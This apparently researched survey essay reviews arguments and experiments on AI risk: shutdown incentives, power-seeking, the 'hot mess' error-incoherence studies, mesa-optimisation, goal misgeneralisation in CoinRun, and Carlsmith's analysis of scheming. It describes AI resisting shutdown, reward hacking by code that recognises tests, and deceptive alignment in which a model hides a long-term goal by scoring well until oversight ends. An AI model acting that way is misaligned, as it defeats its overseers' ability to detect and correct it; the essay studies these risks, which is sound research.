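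Thornley proposes training AI agents to have preferential gaps between shorter and longer courses of events, so that they have no reason to try to prolong their existence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains a theorem of Thornley's that motivates this proposal. It concerns an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under certain assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause the press if it prefers the opposite. An agent with complete preferences leaves the button alone only if the two prospects are exactly equal in value, so even a slight improvement to either one would lead it to interfere. An agent with a preferential gap between them would still have no preference after a small improvement.

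Thorstad objects that solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and it is not yet clear whether developers would accept that. If they did, they would be deliberately building capable agents that do not maximise a single utility function over very long times.

### Bales's three steps

Adam Bales, a philosopher who works on AI risk, separates the argument into three claims: agents that violate the axioms are exploitable, advanced AI will not be exploitable, and knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. He rejects all three, though he thinks a weaker version of the argument survives.

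Bales's discussion of exploitability concentrates on continuity. Suppose an agent prefers a good outcome to a middling one, but will not accept any risk of a terrible outcome, however small, to get the good one. It will then pay a penny to remove a risk of the terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a billion. The agent gets something it values for the penny, so the payment isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look unwise. Bales notes that Gustafsson's argument for continuity shows only this weaker kind of vulnerability. An AI that regards infinite suffering as infinitely bad might have such preferences and see nothing wrong with them.

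Bales judges whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks. Like Bostrom, he thinks a flaw in an agent's preferences does little harm if nobody exploits it. Anyone able to exploit it could often use fraud or threats instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. Company boards survive in competitive markets even though majority voting can give them circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a board of these three will vote for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

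Becoming consistent also has drawbacks. The agent could put the same effort into improving other abilities, and satisfying the axioms even approximately takes computation. The change can even seem harmful to the agent. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will give up resources to exchange C for A, which its designer considers a change for the worse.

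Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full expected utility maximisation plausibly outweigh the benefits, so we should expect competition and training to push AI systems towards it but not all the way. Over a million years, a flaw that keeps causing losses may become worth repairing, but one that nobody exploits might last the whole time.

Bales's objection to the third claim returns to Shah's point that even an agent that pays to trade in a circle fits some utility function, since it may value different things at different times. To predict what an AI system will do, we need to narrow down the utility functions it might have. Bales suggests doing this by studying how current training methods shape goals, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple ones. He adds that once we know that much about an agent's goals, they may be more informative than the mathematics of expected utility.

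### How much we can predict without knowing the goal

A defender of the standard argument might answer that we don't need to know the goal, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests this idea on agents he assumes maximise expected utility. He draws each agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance, and measures the agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about.

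Tarsney proves that if one option leaves open every possibility that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If that option widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible situations, by power or anything else, reliably predicts which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

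His proof uses a choice between two options. With four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of one third each. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving the other three with one sixth each. An agent that is easy to please might give a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome and 5/6 if it raises the probability of a good one. An agent that is hard to please might give a utility of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it rules out an outcome it doesn't want and 1/2 if it raises the probability of the one it wants. Perfect maximisers can therefore prefer different options, depending on what they want.

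The prediction becomes stronger as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, the best position a maximiser could be in. A superintelligence with a good chance of taking over the world would therefore have reason to seek power whatever its goal, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. An agent among many others of similar strength would be much harder to predict. Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their utilities will never change, so his results presuppose that goals persist.

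Thorstad makes a different objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is that even if power would help an agent achieve a goal, it doesn't follow that the agent will seek power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to know that an AI system's other values were too weak to restrain it.

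He applies this to a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that for most ways of shuffling rewards among states, an agent does better by keeping its options open than by shutting down. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland contains enough states, the same theorem implies that the agent does better by going there under most reward functions. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that these states are much alike and treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown. But if the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, it is hard to see why it should matter when the agent is choosing whether to shut down.

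Thorstad's broader point is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would value if its preferences were shuffled. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite preference. How likely an AI system is to have dangerous values likewise depends on how it learned its values, which a count of possible utility functions leaves out.

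## The case that capable systems fail by being inconsistent

An agent can have a goal and still pursue it too erratically to count as a coherent optimiser. Humans often make plans, abandon them and work against themselves. In an essay on AI risk, the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that predictions of catastrophe usually assume a superintelligent system will be supercoherent, his term for behaving much more coherently than any human or human institution. His own hypothesis, the hot mess theory of intelligence, is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

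He had two main reasons. First, when the language models of the time misbehaved, they rarely seemed to be pursuing some other goal. They did something badly thought out, and a small change in the wording of the prompt could make them do something else. Second, he thought that pursuing only one goal was a very strong constraint on a system, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as systems became more intelligent and therefore more complex.

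### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, judging how well each entity's behaviour fitted the pursuit of a single fixed utility function and how free it was of self-undermining behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

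Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities that one group judged more intelligent were mostly those that the other group judged less coherent. The raters also judged machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain the difference, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it well.

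He called the survey a pilot and listed several weaknesses. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. People may also see an intelligent creature as incoherent because they don't understand its plans. Crows, for example, may be as coherent as sea anemones even though we can explain less of what they do.

Readers discussing Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* raised further problems. One imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will never pull the lever, however dry it gets, so it is a poor optimiser, but it may still seem more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is easier to describe. The same reader suspected a selection effect in the list of organisations. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by being well coordinated,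 and one that is neither will seldom come to mind. Cleverness and coordination will then seem to conflict among the listed organisations even if they are unrelated in organisations generally.

The writer Gwern argued that the finding would be little comfort even if it were correct, since humans may be far less consistent than amoebas and still kill them when they pour bleach down a drain. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something similar when he suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If a system became ten times as capable while that fraction fell from 80% to 40%, it would still be five times as effective. Another reader pointed out that developers and markets select for effective capability, so they will favour AI systems that are coherent enough to be useful.

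### Splitting error into bias and variance

The survey measured opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein asked for objective measures to replace them. He later worked with Hägele and colleagues on one, error-incoherence, which they based on a standard way of dividing errors in statistics. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy has a bias. If its reading jumps about each time someone weighs the same bag of flour, it has variance. They divide an AI model's error over repeated attempts as follows:

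error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from variation around that average.

Suppose an early model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.01. Its total error is 0.05 and its error-incoherence is 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2. A later model has a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.004, so its total error is 0.005 and its error-incoherence is 0.8. The later model has a tenth of the error and a lower variance, but its error-incoherence is four times as high because its squared bias fell proportionally more than its variance.

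The measure is simple when each attempt either passes or fails a test. If a model passes with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals *p*, so it is 0.9 for a test the model passes 90% of the time and 0.1 for one it passes 10% of the time. High error-incoherence here means the model fails at things it can usually do, while low error-incoherence means it nearly always fails, which could happen because it optimises for something else or because the test is too hard for it.

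This ambiguity is behind one complaint in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the critique from February 2026. The critique argues that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias that reflects what a model is inclined to do, and that only the second resembles the pursuit of a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he was confused by the distinction, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. But the distinction matters for predicting how a superintelligence would behave, because more capable systems should lose the errors that come from inability and could keep those that come from a wrong goal.

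### Errors on longer tasks

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. These were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question, enough for stable estimates across a set of questions.

One set was GPQA, a collection of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each question, the researchers used ten prompts with different worked examples and collected three answers to each prompt. They asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models for the probability that each option was correct, so that an unsure model would not have to guess. They then sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning. For every model, error-incoherence was higher on the questions that took more reasoning. Qwen3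 models of different sizes showed almost the same increase, although the larger ones were more accurate.

To test programming, they used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model solves each problem by editing code, and automatic tests check the result. Each model attempted the whole set 30 times, with a limit of one hour and 250 messages per problem. Again, the models' errors varied more on problems where they took more actions. The increase was steepest for o3-mini, which started with the lowest error-incoherence, and shallower for o4-mini, which started higher.

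In a third set of questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the models, for example, whether they would object to being disconnected or to having their training objective changed. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to one question about disconnection almost every time, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest. They also let the models reply freely, without answer options. There was no correct answer to measure bias against, so they used a separate model to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how widely the replies were spread. The spread generally grew as the reasoning got longer. A model with a settled wish to avoid disconnection would probably answer more consistently, unless it was hiding that wish.

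Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain all of these results. One commenter on the February critique considered the main finding trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But on a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so making the test harder lowers it. Higher error-incoherence across a set of problems means a larger share of the failures are on tests the model sometimes passes.

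To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided each model's answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. The answers with more reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they divided attempts by the number of actions.

Another critic thought the questions could still explain this result. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can be made to support almost any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more whichever model produced them, and we would learn nothing about the model from the experiment.

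Hägele and colleagues also changed the amount of reasoning directly, by raising the models' reasoning budgets. This made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. So longer reasoning doesn't seem to make a model inconsistent by itself. More likely, models that struggle with a question both reason for longer and give more varied answers.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar association among agents that repeatedly chose between waiting and eating. Among the agents that failed, those whose explanations had the highest density of words such as "because", "if" and "but" contradicted themselves in 1.89% of cases, compared with 0.43% for those with the lowest density. The correlation was very weak (0.04). The researchers counted an explanation as contradictory if it contained statements in favour of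 both waiting and eating, so some of these agents may have been weighing the two options.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, an essay from March 2026, gives several possible reasons why errors would vary more over a long task. An agent may read an important instruction at the start and stop taking it into account thousands of words later. It may never look for information that it could have got by asking one question. Or it may understand the situation fully and choose badly because its values are faulty. The essay's writer expects the first cause to account for most of the variation on long tasks, and proposes testing this by repeating the important information just before the decision and checking whether the agent then acts correctly. Nobody has yet reported the result of this test. If the writer is right, better memory would remove much of the inconsistency,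 and a superintelligent agent would presumably have better memory.

### Errors in larger models

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, so it needs evidence that more capable models are less consistent on the same tasks. Hägele and colleagues looked for this in Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They grouped 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by how long the largest model reasoned about them.

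Larger models did better on every group of questions. On easy questions, their error-incoherence fell with size, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, although the trend there was noisy. The researchers attributed this difference to variance, which fell much more slowly on the hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error. Bias fell at about the same rate in every group. Tests on two other model families, Gemma3 and Llama3, mostly showed the same pattern, except that Llama3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

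They also built a small experiment in which they knew exactly what the right goal was. They wrote a program that moves a point through four dimensions, in short steps, towards the bottom of a bowl that is much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of the program's paths and trained language models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

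The larger models finished closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance as they grew. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. According to the critique, the smaller models missed the bottom because they lacked skill, which doesn't show whether a capable model would have the wrong goal. The design supports this objection, because every path in the training data led towards the same target and the models had no rival goal to learn.

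Hägele and colleagues originally wrote that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", and the critique called this a selective account of mixed results. For example, Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three kinds of evidence, the survey of opinions and the tiny models in the bowl, point clearly towards more incoherence. But the third kind, from tests of language models on real questions, is the most relevant to future AI systems, and its results are mixed. In a revised blog post, the researchers describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

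Tests of newer models give the hot mess view some independent support. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated customer service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably across this period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Even the latest models often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. They usually chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary because they can solve a problem in more ways.

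Some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing every time. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that succeeds 10% of the time scores 0.64. Its score drops to 0 if it improves to 50%, then returns to 0.64 at 90%. A model partway through learning a skill will therefore look less consistent than it did before or will later. Other parts of reliability, such as estimating how likely an answer is to be correct, generally improved with size.

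### Dynamical systems and optimisers

Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect errors to become less consistent, though they did not test this explanation. A language model is a dynamical system, which is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum or the weather. Each word the model writes becomes part of the text that determines its next word. Nothing in this process moves the text, or the actions it describes, towards a goal unless developers train the model to act as an optimiser.

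The researchers argue that making a model act as a coherent optimiser is difficult because, among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed quantity have "measure zero". This means that a system chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them, just as a randomly thrown dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a board. As a model gains abilities, it can encounter more situations and take more kinds of action, so training has to constrain more of its behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay added that reinforcement learning often lacks a fixed objective, because the model learns from outdated attempts and several changing models influence one another.

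The critique's reply was that almost every useful property has measure zero. A random dynamical system would never write grammatical English or do arithmetic, but language models do both, because training searches for these abilities. Developers are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods, so they are searching for optimisers too.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the first part and said it was his point, since developers have to work for every property they want. A perfectly trained model would be a perfect optimiser of its training objective. He wants to know whether an imperfect model will pursue the wrong outcome or no consistent outcome at all. But once he grants that every useful property is equally rare, the rarity of optimisers no longer favours either answer, because having the right goal also has measure zero. The argument then depends on which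 property is easier to train, which only experiments can settle.

### How errors build up

Hägele and colleagues also argue, more directly about long periods, that small random errors accumulate over a series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts is one way to correct them. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from statistical theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same.

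The later model in the example above has a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.004. Averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.001 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging 32 would cut the variance to 0.000125 and the error-incoherence to about 0.11, so most of the remaining error would be consistent. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world usually can't average over attempts like this, because it can't reset the world and try again. It could still compare several plans before acting, and a superintelligent agent with many copies could compare a great many.

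Consistent errors also accumulate, and in the simplest case they accumulate faster than random ones. Suppose each step of a task pushes the result off course by 0.01 in the same direction and adds an independent random error with a variance of 0.01. After one step, the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.01, so nearly all the error is random. After 100 steps, the squared bias and the variance are both 1, so each accounts for half the error. After 10,000 steps, the squared bias is 10,000 and the variance is 100, so random variation makes up about 1% of the error.

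Real agents are more complicated, since they notice and correct some of their mistakes, while other mistakes lead to new ones. In the bowl experiment, error-incoherence rose with each step, the opposite of what happens in this simple case. But the simple case still shows why a trend over hours of work can't be extended to a million years. An agent whose behaviour looks mostly random in tests could have a slight consistent tendency that eventually matters more than the randomness.

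### What kind of failure to expect

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The critique's main objection is that the proportions of bias and variance in an error don't show how large the error is. Its writer imagined a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, and asked why the model's high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position to be in. If such a model pursued a goal it had not been trained on, he would expect the goal to differ between copies and change over time.

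This would make a very long project against human interests much less likely, because the copies would work against each other. But the experiments measured how much answers vary, and answers can vary while the goal stays the same, as they do for the rock-paper-scissors player. To support Sohl-Dickstein's prediction, researchers would need to measure whether the goals vary, which is harder because they would first have to identify them. The paper acknowledges that its method requires a known target, such as a correct answer or a set of tests, and so can't measure much about open-ended or hidden objectives.

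The critique's writer also accused the paper of ignoring deceptive schemers, meaning systems that hide a goal and behave well until they can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that scheming counts as bias because it consistently brings about an outcome the developers don't want. The critique's writer answered in the comments that a schemer would appear friendly while anyone was measuring it, so its visible errors would be ordinary mistakes and its error-incoherence could be high.

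David Johnston, a commenter who defended the paper, explained why the split between bias and variance might still be informative. Many people who fear misaligned AI expect models to become competent in new situations before they reliably have the right goals there. A competent system with a wrong goal would pursue that goal effectively, so it should fail in the same way each time. If models' failures are mostly random, that is some evidence against this prediction. Johnston thought the evidence so far was extremely weak, but he was glad someone had found a way to study the question.

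Hägele and colleagues revised their paper in response to the criticism. The abstract they presented at a 2026 machine learning conference used "incoherence" throughout, while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". They also agreed that they had overstated some of the implications for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the sloppier parts of the blog post, which was written much more hastily than the paper.

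He did not withdraw the main prediction. He still thinks that the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors is extremely robust, and that smarter models will take on longer tasks. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because patterns in how small models improve have often held in much larger ones. He argues that developers are working to reduce their models' total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides between bias and variance.

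Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay described how the pattern might break down. A sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and use its intelligence to become more coherent, as Omohundro expected. Sohl-Dickstein thought people may do something similar when they form an organisation with a mission. He proposed watching for signs that intelligence and coherence were starting to rise together, and wrote that we should then worry about the more frightening kind of misalignment.

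### Consistent errors that come from training

Hägele and colleagues also describe a case in which they expect consistent errors to outweigh inconsistent ones. They divide bias into two parts. The first is the average difference between what the model does and what its training objective rewards. They name it after mesa-optimisers, trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on some internal objective. The second is the difference between the training objective and what the developers wanted.

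Suppose developers want working software, and reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model learns to make the tests pass by any means, including writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Its behaviour matches the training objective perfectly, so all its bias is in the second part. Further training on the same reward would only make this behaviour more reliable.

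The researchers believe the second part of the bias was negligible in their experiments, because the tasks had correct answers or well-defined targets. They worry that it would make up most of the error where developers specify the objective badly, because greater capability drives both the variance and the first part of the bias towards zero. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers intended. By their own account, a sufficiently capable system could still consistently pursue a wrong goal if its developers had mistakenly rewarded that goal.

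## The case that trained systems consistently pursue an unintended goal

Developers can reward exactly the behaviour they want and still end up with a system that pursues something else. If two goals would earn the same score on every training task, training can't distinguish a model with the right goal from one with the wrong goal. The difference appears only later, in situations where the two goals require different actions. A system with the wrong goal would then fail in the same direction each time, unlike the erratic systems that Sohl-Dickstein expects.

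### A trained model as a second optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Neural networks that label images generally aren't optimisers either. Training makes them good at labelling, but they don't search for anything themselves.

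Training searches through possible networks, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in whichever direction improves its score. Hubinger and colleagues call this procedure the base optimiser and the score its base objective. Some of the networks it could find will run a search of their own, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses to rank its plans is its mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the mesa-optimiser is one level below the base optimiser.

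The mesa-objective is whatever criterion for choosing actions happened to produce good scores during training, and nobody writes it. When training ends, the base objective, which determined those scores, stops influencing what the model does, and the model keeps choosing by its mesa-objective.

Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, and one result was the human brain, which makes plans. But people don't generally care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present this only as an evocative analogy for trained systems and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

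Training may produce a model that searches because a small search program can handle many different situations. A chess program that stored a reply to every position would be impossibly large, but one that looks ahead needs only the rules and a way to judge positions, and it can handle positions that never came up in training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search, to be more likely when the tasks are varied, when the network is large enough to contain a search procedure, and when training favours compact solutions. Memory also makes them more likely, because a search has to keep track of what it has tried. Penalising a model for taking a long time makes them less likely, because looking ahead is slow.

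Current reasoning models fit much of this description. Developers train them on many kinds of task and let them compare alternatives at length before they act. It is less clear that the models rank those alternatives by a single objective. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but said in a footnote that they were unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

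### How a model can match its training and have the wrong goal

Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the objective used in training and the objective the trained model pursues. A badly chosen training objective is a separate problem, which Hubinger and colleagues call outer misalignment. If a company rewards a cleaning robot for leaving no visible dust, and the robot sweeps the dust under a rug, the misalignment is outer because the company chose the wrong objective. If the company rewards the robot for floors that are actually clean, and the robot learns to value a full dust bag, the objective was right and the misalignment is inner. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts that correspond to outer and inner misalignment.

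Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner misalignment with a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both get perfect scores, however many mazes they practise on. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, both agents still navigate skilfully, but the first goes to a door and the second goes to a red object.

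A model with the wrong mesa-objective can still score well in several ways. One is proxy alignment, in which the model values something that correlated with the base objective in training. A robot that values sweeping dusty floors will clean them, but given the chance, it may scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. A robot that values having dust in its vacuum cleaner may vacuum up the soil from a potted plant.

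In approximate alignment, the mesa-objective is almost the same as the base objective, but the network can't represent the base objective exactly. The error may be harmless in ordinary situations. But a powerful optimiser looks for whatever scores highest on its mesa-objective, and this search may lead it out of ordinary situations and into one where the two objectives differ a great deal.

A model can also behave well because of a mistaken belief. A robot that wanted to reduce the amount of matter would make a good cleaner as long as it believed that cleaning destroys dirt. Its behaviour would change once it learned that cleaning doesn't destroy matter, even though its goal stayed the same. If the robot operated for a very long time, an observer could easily mistake this for a change of goal.

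Deceptive alignment worries researchers most. A deceptively aligned model has a different goal from the base objective, understands that it is in training, and performs well so that training will leave its goal unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must care about what happens after the next update to its parameters, it must know that training is selecting it for some objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point. The first condition requires a goal that extends over time, because a model that cares only about its current task gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

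### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports an early demonstration of a trained agent that competently did the wrong thing. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

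The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. It still avoided the hazards, but it often missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points. But in training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same points, and the agent had learned something closer to "go to the end".

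More varied training made the mistake less common. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a little variation was enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin even though the coin was always at the right in its training levels. The agent kept learning in the new levels, where it received no information about rewards.

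Varying the coin's position was an easy remedy because the researchers knew which two things had always gone together. Developers of a general-purpose agent would have to think of every feature of its training that happens to coincide with success, including those people don't notice.

The CoinRun agent shows that a system can keep its skills in a new situation and use them consistently to reach the wrong result, but not that the agent was a mesa-optimiser. It might have compared routes to the right-hand wall, or it might just have learned to keep moving right and jump when it met an obstacle. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser by its internal workings, so the agent's behaviour alone can't show whether it was one.

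Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) apply the same concern to human-level AI in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They argue that a system developed by present methods could learn misaligned goals that carry over to situations outside its training, and could seek power to achieve them. This would require goals that extend beyond the next few minutes of a game.

### Can short training episodes produce long-term goals?

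In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from separate attempts at a task, called episodes. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an episode as roughly the period over which training actively pressures the model to do well. This may differ from what the developers call an episode.

Carlsmith focuses mainly on two kinds of model that understand their own training and try to score well in it. One kind wants only reward on the current episode. The other, which he calls a schemer, tries to score well to gain power later for itself or other AIs. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, so he asks where such a goal could come from.

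An agent might be trained to mine gold in one-day episodes, with a reward for each gram it has by evening. One morning it can either pan for gold and get 5 grams, or spend the day digging a mine that will produce 100 grams tomorrow. An agent that wants as much gold as possible over its whole life digs the mine and scores 0 for the day, while one that cares only about today's gold pans and scores 5. If training includes choices like this, gradient descent weakens the long-term goal. Without such choices, the two agents score the same and the long-term goal may survive.

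One reason to expect long-term goals is that an aim such as "get gold" has no end date unless something adds one. To pursue gold only until the end of an episode, the model would have to represent, at least roughly, when the episode ends. Training does not favour learning this limit if the unlimited goal produces the same scores.

Another reason training might produce schemers is that many different goals could lead a model to scheme. If scoring well in training is a good way to get power, almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to score well, whether the goal is making paperclips or proving theorems. A much narrower range of goals leads to high scores in models that aren't schemers. Carlsmith thinks training might therefore arrive at a schemer's goal by chance and then reinforce it. Gradient descent might also turn a model with short-term goals into a schemer, if that were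 the easiest way to improve its scores.

Developers may also want an AI to have long-term goals. A company that wants an AI to run a business will want it to consider next year's profits. The company could make each training episode last for months, but it would then have to wait months for each reward. It could instead use short episodes in which the model writes a plan and a grader judges how well the plan would work over several years.

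However, the gold example shows that training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces the model's reward on the episode. Developers can look for such cases and add them to the training. This works best before the model understands its situation. An agent that knows how training works would see that digging the mine could lead gradient descent to change its goal, so it would pan for gold today and wait for a better opportunity. Developers could then no longer detect its long-term goal from its scores. Much therefore depends on whether the model acquires the long-term goal before or after it understands its situation.

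Carlsmith also doubts that gradient descent could easily turn another kind of model into a schemer. Gradient descent makes many small changes, each of which has to improve the score, and a partly formed long-term goal might not improve it. Schemers also have to work out why a good score serves their goal and check whether it is time to stop cooperating, while a model whose goal is a good score can start on the task. Developers could make this extra reasoning a bigger disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

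Scheming might not protect the goal either, because gradient descent keeps adjusting the model while it schemes and may alter its goal. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the further objection that a model that behaves well only to get power later will behave the same way whatever it wants the power for. Its scores then no longer depend on what its goal is, so the goal could change from one long-term aim to another during training.

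Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans, trained on varied long tasks with the standard methods of 2023. He based this personal estimate on arguments and had no experiments that measured how often long-term goals arise. He thought training on shorter tasks could reduce the risk.

Even a schemer might plan much less far ahead than an agent that optimises coherently over cosmological time. Its goal needs to extend only far enough to make waiting worthwhile, perhaps until it can escape human control, which might be a few years away. Carlsmith's argument that goals have no natural end date would also apply to later centuries, but a model could scheme without caring what happens then.

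### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

Researchers who have since looked for evidence have focused on reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader (whatever scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

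Asking the model, or stating the grader's preferences in a prompt, works badly because capable models often recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what the models believed. They worked at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy's documents indicated that the grader preferred, say, single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

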